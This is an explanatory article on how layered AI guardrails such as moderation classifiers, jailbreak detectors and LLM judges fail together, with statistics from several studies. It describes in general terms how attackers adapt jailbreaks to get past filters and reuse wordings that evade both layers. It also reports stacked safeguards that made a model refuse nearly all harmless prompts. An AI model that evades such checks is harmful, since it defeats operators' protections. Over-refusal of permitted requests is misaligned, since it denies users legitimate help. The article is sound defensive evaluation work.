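Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is above zero and the versions fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, even if the teams never communicated. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example in which all the failures fall on 1% of the inputs. A single version fails on 0.58% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 0.003%. They actually fail together on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as many.

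The same can happen with guardrails. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests are hard for any check to catch, perhaps because their wording is almost entirely neutral. In the table, the two layers miss requests independently within this group and within the other 800.

| | Requests | Moderation misses | Detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 (5%) | 140 (17.5%) | 7 |
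| Hard | 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 128 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) | 135 (13.5%) |

The overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but φ is now 0.41. The layers can be this correlated without a common flaw if both do badly on the same fifth of the requests.

The share of a measured correlation that comes from difficulty is hard to estimate. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences around a small chat model and estimated each harmful task's difficulty from how often attacks succeeded on the undefended model. With the strongest defence excluded, difficulty accounted for 71% of the average association between pairs of defences. On a second model that refused more readily, it accounted for only 34%. Yang obtained figures from 32% to 62% on a single set of agent actions, depending partly on which other checks were used to measure difficulty, and concluded that the share couldn't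 be determined from the data.

### What layers have in common

Layers can also miss the same requests because they learned from the same examples. Two layers trained on one public collection of jailbreaks will tend to recognise the styles in that collection and miss newer ones. Shared training data is the usual reason combined machine-learning models make the same errors, although most of the defences in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test had no training data in common.

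Another possible cause is that a judge and the chatbot it protects share a model, so the same argument may fool both. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected something similar to explain their results, since all their defences protected the same chat model and several read signals from inside it. Difficulty explained most of the association on that model, so they didn't need this explanation, but their test couldn't rule it out.

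Buying the second layer from another vendor may not help much. Yang found that language-model judges from different vendors tended to miss the same dangerous actions, about as much as judges from the same vendor did. This is plausible, since the vendors' models presumably learned from much of the same text.

### Layers with different strengths

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team finds the same inputs hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later dropped this assumption and gave each way of writing the program its own difficulty function. The variance in the earlier formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one layer are easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than the product of their separate failure rates.

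A moderation classifier and a jailbreak detector have a better chance of this than two similar classifiers, because they look for different things. Suppose half of the 1,000 jailbreaks are role-plays with a neutrally worded request, and half are moral dilemmas with an openly violent request. Within each type, assume that one layer's misses are independent of the other's.

| | Moderation misses | Detector misses | Both miss |
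|---|---|---|---|
| 500 role-plays, neutral request | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 500 moral dilemmas, violent request | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| All 1,000 | 20% | 30% | 3% |

The overall rates haven't changed, but the joint miss rate is half the product of the two layers' overall miss rates, and φ is about −0.16. Even without assuming independence within each type, an operator can be sure that the joint miss rate is at most 7.5%, because the better layer on each half misses 10% of the first and 5% of the second. The overall rates alone guarantee only that it is at most 20%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore urge people who test intrusion detectors to report results by type of attack. They use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

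A mixed test set can also make a pair of layers look better than it is. If 1,000 plain harmful requests are added to the case in which φ is 0.4, and moderation misses 5% of them while the detector, as intended, passes them all, φ across the 2,000 requests falls to 0.07. It falls because moderation catches most of the plain requests that the detector passes, even though neither layer has become better at catching jailbreaks. An operator who wants to know whether each layer catches what the other misses should calculate φ only on requests that both should catch.

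Littlewood and Strigini point out that the two best layers don't always make the best pair. Suppose the operator can add one of two detectors to a moderation classifier that misses 20% of jailbreaks. The first detector misses 25% and has a φ of 0.5 with the classifier, which gives a joint miss rate of 13.7%. The second misses 35% but has a φ of 0.1, which gives 8.9%. The second is the better choice, even though it misses more jailbreaks on its own.

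Yang found that extra rules for cloud services reduced the miss rate of a rule-based check from 13.9% to 11.1%, but adding those rules to any set of three judges in the study stopped no more dangerous actions. Every set had already caught all the dangerous actions that the new rules picked up.

### An adversary who looks for common weaknesses

All these calculations treat φ as a fixed property of two layers, but an attacker can change it. Littlewood and Strigini compare two ways of attacking a group of servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, guessing them all takes several times as much effort as guessing one. But an attacker who finds a back door in software that all the servers use can get into the rest with hardly any extra effort. Similarly, someone who finds a wording that both of a chatbot's layers misjudge can get past the second layer with hardly any extra effort.

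People also reuse jailbreaks that work. Suppose the joint miss rate is 13.3% one month, and the next month one in five jailbreaks repeats a wording that previously got past both layers. If the rest are like the first month's, the joint miss rate rises to about 31% and φ rises from 0.4 to 0.62, even though neither layer has changed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed think the comparison with redundant software fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. The older models assume that inputs arrive with fixed, if unknown, probabilities. That assumption suits a reactor with two versions of its shutdown program, because nobody is selecting emergencies that both versions handle badly, but an attacker can search for inputs that both guardrails miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend reporting who or what generated the attacks alongside any estimate of φ, and treating results from a weak adversary as the best case.

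### Three separate questions

Test results can be hard to interpret because "both layers failed" can mean more than one thing. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that each need their own test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can someone get the same harms past each layer? | Attack each layer separately, with wordings chosen for that layer |
| Does one input get past both layers? | Give both layers the same inputs |
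| What gets past the assembled system? | Attack the whole system at once |

Suppose a tester has ten harmful requests and, for each, finds one wording that gets past moderation and another that gets past the jailbreak detector. Each layer alone then misses at least one wording of every request. But if the detector catches every wording that moderation missed, and moderation catches every wording that the detector missed, the two layers together block all 20 texts. Someone who saw only the results for each layer alone might wrongly conclude that the second layer is useless.

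The formula for the joint miss rate applies to the second question, because A and B must describe the same input. The test proposed for the trolley case, which runs moderation on every jailbreak the detector missed, also addresses that question. Answering it doesn't show what a separate attack on each layer would find. Two layers might do well on a collection of old jailbreaks and still let through every harm on the list once someone rewords the requests to target one layer at a time.

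The joint miss rate on a fixed set of texts also doesn't show how well the assembled system would hold up, because a person whose first wording fails can try another. If each attempt had a 13.3% chance of getting past both layers and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 1 − 0.867¹⁰, or about 76%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance may be higher if the person learns from each refusal, or lower if they keep making small changes to a poor idea.

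The full system can also be safer than the joint miss rate suggests, because the main model may refuse a request that passed both checks, or a check on the output may catch the answer. The formula no longer applies exactly if the first layer masks personal data before the second one runs, as OpenAI's library allows, because the second layer then checks an altered request.

Anthropic's paid testers addressed the third question by attacking a complete system. This is the result an operator most needs before launch, but it doesn't show which layer stopped an attack or whether removing a layer would have made any difference.

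### The price in false alarms

Yang notes that when either layer can block a request on its own, a harmful request gets through only if both layers miss it, but a harmless one is blocked if even one layer flags it by mistake.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are jailbreaks with a harmful purpose and 99,900 are harmless. Each layer has a false alarm rate of 1%, and the false alarms are independent. The miss rates are still 20% and 30%, with φ at 0.4.

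| | Moderation alone | Both layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 80 | about 87 | about 7 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 1,988 | 989 |

The detector flags 999 harmless requests, but moderation has already flagged about ten of them, so the detector adds 989 false alarms. That is about 148 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful request stopped. If the misses were independent, the detector would catch 14 harmful requests that moderation missed, and the ratio would be about 71. At the largest possible φ, the detector would still add 989 false alarms but would stop no additional harmful requests.

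Unlike correlation between misses, correlation between false alarms helps the operator. If that correlation were also 0.4, the detector would add about 593 false alarms, and if both layers flagged exactly the same harmless requests, it would add none. Ideally, the two layers would miss different harmful requests but flag the same harmless ones. Such a pair may be hard to find, because layers that look for different things will probably disagree about harmless requests too.

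Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven defences on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. When they tested the defences one at a time, at least one of them led to a refusal for 60 of the prompts. If the refusals had been independent, that number would have been 81, so the defences were often wrong about the same prompts. But with all seven defences together, the system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that it hadn't refused with any single defence. Some of the defences altered the prompt or the model's instructions, and the combined changes led to new refusals. A moderation classifier and a jailbreak detector that only pass or block a request shouldn't interact in this way.

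The assumed 1% false alarm rate may also be optimistic. One of those defences, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of general instructions, flagged 26% of the same 100 harmless prompts. Ordinary users send fewer requests that resemble harmful ones, but a chatbot for nurses or crime novelists might receive many. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector would add about 4,945 false alarms for the same seven catches.

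### When the trade is worth making

Adding the detector makes sense if stopping one more harmful request is worth blocking about 148 more harmless ones. Most people would say it is when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but it probably isn't when the request is for shoplifting advice that anyone can find elsewhere. An operator who sends flagged requests to another model, as Anthropic does, can also tolerate more false alarms than one who returns an error.

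The ratio of false alarms to extra catches falls quickly as attacks become more common. With 1,000 jailbreaks among the 100,000 requests, the detector would catch about 67 more and add 980 false alarms, or roughly 15 for each extra catch. A public chatbot that attracts people who enjoy breaking it could see attacks this often. An internal tool for an accounting department almost certainly doesn't, and its ratio could easily be several thousand rather than 148.

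The trade-off looks worse if the main model would have refused most of these jailbreaks anyway. If it would have refused nine in ten of the extra requests the detector catches, seven catches prevent less than one harmful answer on average. The application then blocks nearly 1,500 harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents.

Lowering moderation's threshold might also catch the same seven requests without the expense of a second layer. An operator willing to accept 989 more false alarms could test this by lowering the threshold until it produces that many, then counting how many more jailbreaks it catches. If it catches more than seven, the second layer is the worse choice, particularly since it also adds running costs and delays. But a lower threshold won't help much with neutrally worded jailbreaks, which a detector that looks for something else might catch.

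## What tests of layered guardrails have found

To do this arithmetic for a real pair of layers, an operator needs to know how often both miss the same request. Few published tests record that, because most score guardrails one at a time.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten published jailbreak techniques against whole pipelines, in which a filter checks the request and then the answer. They merged five public prompt collections, removed near-duplicates and paired each of the 417 remaining harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. They tested seven chat models and six filters, and used GPT-4 to judge whether answers were harmful.

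One study found that nearly every jailbreak technique it tested could be detected by at least one filter. It argues that earlier studies, which attacked models without filters, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

The table shows how each filter did on plain prompts and on jailbreaks. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of requests that each filter caught before the model answered, across the eight jailbreak techniques used against GPT-4o.

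| Filter | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, by technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 10% to 76% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 38% to 95% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 99% to 100% |
| InjecGuard, a prompt-injection detector | 47% | 6% | 24% to 100% |
| GradSafe, which reads signals inside a model | 97% | 12% | 0% to 97% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a judge | 99% | 14% | 94% to 100% |

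PromptGuard caught nearly every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. Including a filter that flags almost everything guarantees that "at least one filter" detects any technique, so the finding depends on o3's results. That model did well on all eight techniques, but it flagged one harmless prompt in seven and took about seven seconds per request.

The claim that "at least one filter" catches an attack is also weaker than the claim that "the deployed pair" does, because the successful filter can change from one technique to the next. An operator has to choose filters before knowing which technique someone will use. With one technique, OpenAI's moderation caught 10% of the requests and GradSafe caught none, so an operator running those two would have stopped at most 10% at the input. InjecGuard caught all of them, but only operators who had installed it would have benefited.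 An operator could avoid the choice by running all six filters, but PromptGuard would then block every harmless request.

Xin and colleagues also report how many harmful prompts passed both the input and output checks, but some of those figures can't be right. For one technique on GPT-4o, they report that PromptGuard caught 99% of the requests but that 29% passed both checks, when no more than 1% could have. The input detection rates are probably safer to use.

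The false alarm rates come from a hard test in which each harmless prompt shares its subject with a harmful one. Filters wrongly flagged requests for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved and a poem about the Holocaust. Ordinary users would trigger fewer false alarms, but a philosophy student asking about the trolley problem might not.

One result suggests that filters and refusal training can fail together. The two Llama models in the test were harder to jailbreak than the other open models, but successful attacks on them tended to be harder for the filters to detect. If that holds more widely, guardrails are most likely to miss the jailbreaks that also get past a model's own refusals.

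### How strongly safeguards fail together

Xin and colleagues scored each filter alone, so their results can't show how much two filters' misses overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured that overlap for seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small open chat model from 2023, and repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B, released the same year. They used 100 harmful tasks and ran their main attack three times against each safeguard.

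One safeguard was an 8-billion-parameter guard model that classifies requests and answers under a safety policy. Another was a filter, much like a perplexity check, that measures how predictable the text is. The rest were a test for odd-looking tokens, two linear probes, a system prompt urging the model to refuse, and a check that sends the model several slightly altered copies of a request and takes a majority vote.

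A correlation between two safeguards is hard to interpret without a baseline. To get one, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly ran the same attack on the model with no safeguards and recorded which of the 100 tasks drew a harmful answer. The results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.620 because some tasks drew harmful answers more easily than others, so two safeguards that did nothing would show about the same correlation.

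Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs were above 0.620, but by no more than 0.026, and the comparison runs, which had no safeguard, varied from 0.564 to 0.658. So no pair failed together measurably more often than two runs with no safeguard. This doesn't mean the safeguards were independent, since they clearly failed on many of the same tasks, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute those shared failures to any particular combination of safeguards.

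The six pairs that included the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110. The highest of these, for the guard model and the predictability filter, is the closest thing in the study to moderation paired with jailbreak detection. A φ of 0.110 looks like near-independence, but attacks succeeded on 3% of tasks against the guard model and 72% against the filter, and with rates so far apart the ceiling is

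φ_max = √(0.03 × 0.28 / (0.72 × 0.97)) ≈ 0.11.

The pair is therefore at or very near its ceiling. On almost every task where an attack beat the guard model, an attack also beat the filter.

Those figures come from attacking each safeguard separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them and the filter blocked none, so the two together would have blocked no more than the guard model alone. But when they used 100 prompts from an older attack that adds unreadable text, the filter blocked all of them, including the two that the guard model missed.

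### From single layers to an assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked guardrail layers both individually and as assembled systems. They checked whether an operator can estimate the attack success rate against a whole system by testing each layer alone and counting the tasks that got past every one.

| System on Vicuna 7B | Predicted from single layers | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
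| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Predictability filter and odd-token test | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Odd-token test and altered copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The prediction was too optimistic for all six systems, although the difference for the full set is too small to mean much. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone, so adding the second layer gave no measurable protection. Six layers cut the attack success rate from 65% to 57%, less than half the predicted improvement.

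Attacks succeeded 7 times in 300 with all seven safeguards and 9 times with the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The shortcut also underestimated false refusals. It predicted that the full system would refuse 60 of the 100 harmless prompts mentioned earlier, but the system refused 83. The full system also refused all but two of another 400 harmless prompts, which came from a collection designed to expose overcautious models. The model without safeguards refused only 16% of those 400, so the safeguards made it nearly useless for that kind of question.

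On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The number of blocked prompts can therefore overstate how much protection a guardrail adds.

These are small, old models, and a modern chatbot's refusals may interact with its guardrails differently. The harm ratings are also uncertain. Software graded the answers. One of the researchers reread 618 of them, mostly difficult cases, and rated 494 as harmful, compared with the software's 402. Using the human ratings raised the attack success rates by up to six percentage points but didn't change the main conclusion about pairs.

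### Rules combined with language models

The best evidence that layers of different kinds are less likely to fail together comes from another setting, Yang's test of checks on AI agents' actions. The test used 1,119 actions with known correct verdicts, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text. The others were four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

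| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The rules alone performed slightly worse than the second judge, but adding them to the first judge improved protection much more than adding the second judge did. Yang found correlated misses in all six pairs of judges, but no correlation distinguishable from zero in any of the four pairings of the rules with a judge. Two judges gave as much protection as about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, while the rules with one judge gave as much as about 1.8 to 2.1.

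Yang also tested adding either the rules or a fourth judge to each of the four possible sets of three judges. Across the four sets, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22. These figures count a judge's request for human review as a miss. If such requests count as catches, the figures are 31 for the rules and 21 for the fourth judge.

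How a test counts requests for human review matters because one judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person handles those requests and 9.8% if nobody does. An operator would need to know which case applies before comparing layers.

The test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but it did not establish that they are independent. With only seven joint misses, the exact 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The data also failed to meet the standard for independence that Yang had set in advance.

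The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because Yang's project had tuned them on one and patched them after finding gaps with the other. They missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two collections and 53% in the third.

The result was weaker on an outside collection of 558 dangerous commands. The rules missed 431 of them, and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. The misses of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Those of two judges were still closer to complete overlap, but the difference was smaller than in the earlier result.

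Yang compares the judge pairs with safeguards for chat models, whose correlations with one another range from 0.30 to 0.75. That range comes from an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, and the figures given above are their current ones.

It's unclear which of Yang's pairs a moderation classifier and a jailbreak detector would resemble. Pairing a perplexity check with Llama Guard is a little like pairing rules with a judge, because a perplexity check works very differently from a language model. OpenAI's moderation classifier and its jailbreak judge are more like two judges, since both are built on language models. But Yang's judges were all given the same question about each action, while moderation and jailbreak detection check for different things. They might therefore miss the same inputs less often, but Yang's data can't show whether they do.

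Yang also found that the service running one judge silently substituted an older model for the requested one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the log field naming the model used. An operator who tests a pair of layers but doesn't log that field may later run a different pair without knowing it.

### Attacks that adapt to the guardrails

Yang's figures come from a fixed list of actions, and nobody rewrote an action after a layer blocked it, as a determined attacker would. If an attacker learned to avoid all the rules, the pair in the table would miss everything the judge missed, and the joint miss rate on the same actions would rise from 1.3% to 10.5%. The rate could go higher if the attacker also tried to evade the judge. Yang therefore warns operators not to treat a reading of nearly two independent layers as protection against someone looking for what both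 layers miss.

Xin and colleagues ran a small test of an adaptive attack on the chat model Mistral 7B, with OpenAI's moderation as the only filter. The attack succeeded on 97.6% of requests without the filter, 28.4% with it, and 88.3% after they adapted the attack to the filter.

The filter cut the ordinary attack's success rate by 69 percentage points, but the adapted attack's by only nine. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters still make jailbreaking take more effort, which is true, but the average number of rounds per request rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, a small increase for software that can run unattended. They tested only one technique and one filter this way, so the drop in effectiveness may be larger or smaller for other filters or for two filters used together.

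Every automated attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised against a safeguard took that safeguard into account, but the results still depended heavily on the attack. They compared two unrelated kinds, a large one that tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per task and a small one that tried 24. The table shows how often each got a harmful answer from Vicuna 7B.

| Safeguard | Large attack | Small attack |
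|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt urging refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Altered copies with a vote | 65% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Odd-token test | 74% | 24% |
| Predictability filter | 72% | 24% |

Someone who had run only the large attack would keep the guard model and might discard the other safeguards. The small attack got past the guard model about six times as often with a thirtieth of the attempts, so more attempts can't explain its success. The refusal prompt did nothing against the large attack but was the most effective safeguard against the small one.

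In 300 attempts with the small attack, the guard model reduced the number of harmful answers from 67 to 58. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the attack failed in 81% of attempts against the guard model, but it also failed in 78% of attempts with no safeguard. This comparison may slightly understate the guard model's effect, because in the main experiment the attacks on a protected model started from prompts already developed against the unprotected model and then continued searching. Even so, the guard model did far less here than a reader who saw only the 3% would expect.

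The average correlation between comparison runs on the bare model was also lower with the small attack, at 0.296 instead of 0.620. Again, no pair of safeguards differed clearly from that level. The finding about pairs therefore held for both attacks, but the ranking of single safeguards changed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite research in which staged attacks defeated a layered pipeline.

### Commercial guardrails

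The tests described so far mostly used open models or research tools. In January and February 2025, researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, tested guardrails that companies offer to developers, and reported the results in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. They started with 990 prompts, a third each harmless, borderline and harmful, and made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. They also asked ordinary language models whether each prompt was harmful.

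| System | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful prompts caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| LangKit | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| NeMo, using GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4, asked a simple question | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |

The table in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* appears to have its two detection column headings reversed. It lists 66.5% as Lakera Guard's detection rate for jailbreaks, but that is the average of its rates across the categories of plain harmful prompts. The version here swaps the headings.

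Under OpenAI's definition, a jailbreak detector is supposed to pass a plain harmful request, so LLM Guard's 0.2% detection rate on such prompts is close to what it should be. The researchers treat these near-zero rates as a serious failure, which they would be for a product sold as complete protection. The results are a strong argument against installing a jailbreak detector without moderation, but a weaker one against the detectors themselves.

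*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the essay that accompanies the paper, adds that some detectors flagged any question inside a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. It describes this as a reaction to superficial patterns, though some operators might want such prompts flagged. The false alarm rates in the table exclude them.

They also found that language models often answered requests that the same models, when asked, classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classification conflicted with its behaviour on about 30% of prompts, though that figure includes prompts it classified as harmless but refused. The finding is some evidence that a second copy of the chatbot's own model can be a useful guardrail, despite the worry that one argument might fool both copies.

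A vote among three language models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. The test had only 100 prompts, including the harmless ones, so the improvement amounts to fewer than four additional detections.

The advantage of general language models has since narrowed. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor to that benchmark, tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised moderation filters now match the best general models, both catching 93% to 96% of harmful content. The specialised filters are also typically about five times as fast. In jailbreak detection, general models still had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets, and a lower median false alarm rate.

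This suggests an operator might do best with a specialised moderation filter and a general model as the jailbreak judge. But Waibl and colleagues scored the two tasks separately and didn't measure how such a pair performs together. They also left borderline content out of the moderation test, which probably raised every system's score.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* comes closer to testing content moderation and jailbreak detection together. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that the guardrails built into other companies' platforms leave gaps. However, it kept the three cloud platforms anonymous and gave each the same underlying model. The researchers turned on both content moderation and prompt-attack detection at the strictest settings and finished testing before 10 March 2025.

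One test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that people had previously judged successful. In a separate run, the input filters were turned off to see what the model and the output filters would stop without them. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks and gave harmful answers to 14.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Harmful answers caught by output filter |
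|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 | 9 of 14 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 | 13 of 14 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 | 8 of 14 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions. Platform 1 rarely blocked harmless prompts but missed roughly two in five jailbreaks. Its exact miss rate is uncertain because Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 lists 65 of the 123 jailbreaks as blocked and 51 as missed, leaving seven unaccounted for. Most of the jailbreaks that each platform missed used role-play.

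Platform 2's input filters stopped 112 of the 123 jailbreaks, but the model refused 109 without the filters, so it would have given a harmful answer to only about 14 if it behaved the same way each time. Among the jailbreaks that got past the input filters, five led to a harmful answer on Platform 1 and none did on Platforms 2 and 3.

### Results for moderation paired with jailbreak detection

Unit 42's figures are the only ones here that come from running content moderation and jailbreak detection together on commercial platforms. The combined input checks missed 9% of jailbreaks on Platform 2 and 7% on Platform 3. With only 123 jailbreaks tested, the true rate for Platform 2 could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Unit 42 didn't report which check blocked each prompt, so the results can't show whether either platform needed both.

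Results from Xin and colleagues can fill part of that gap, because OpenAI's moderation and InjecGuard checked requests made from the same harmful prompts with the same techniques. InjecGuard looks for injected instructions, which makes it close to a jailbreak detector but not quite the same. The two catch rates set limits on how much the pair could have caught together, depending on how much their catches overlap. The table shows four of the eight techniques used against GPT-4o.

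| Technique | Moderation caught | InjecGuard caught | Possible range for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 64% | 24% | 64% to 88% |
| C | 48% | 30% | 48% to 78% |
| D | 76% | 46% | 76% to 100% |

With technique B, moderation caught 64% of requests and InjecGuard caught only 24%, so for at least 40% of requests, moderation must have caught what InjecGuard missed. Cases like the trolley prompt are therefore common, at least with these two filters. With technique A, InjecGuard caught at least 90% of requests that moderation missed. With technique C, the published totals show only that the pair missed between 22% and 52% of requests.

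The CeSIA tests give a much tighter limit for plain harmful requests. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model, caught about 63% of them and Prompt Guard caught about 5%, so the two together would have caught between about 63% and 68%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed directly tested one pairing of moderation with jailbreak detection, a guard model and a predictability filter. The results were unusually lopsided, because the filter caught either everything or nothing depending on the attack. Their tests of other pairs and Yang's tests of rules and judges show how layers can fail together in general, but they don't give operators a usable rate for how often moderation and jailbreak detection both miss the same input.
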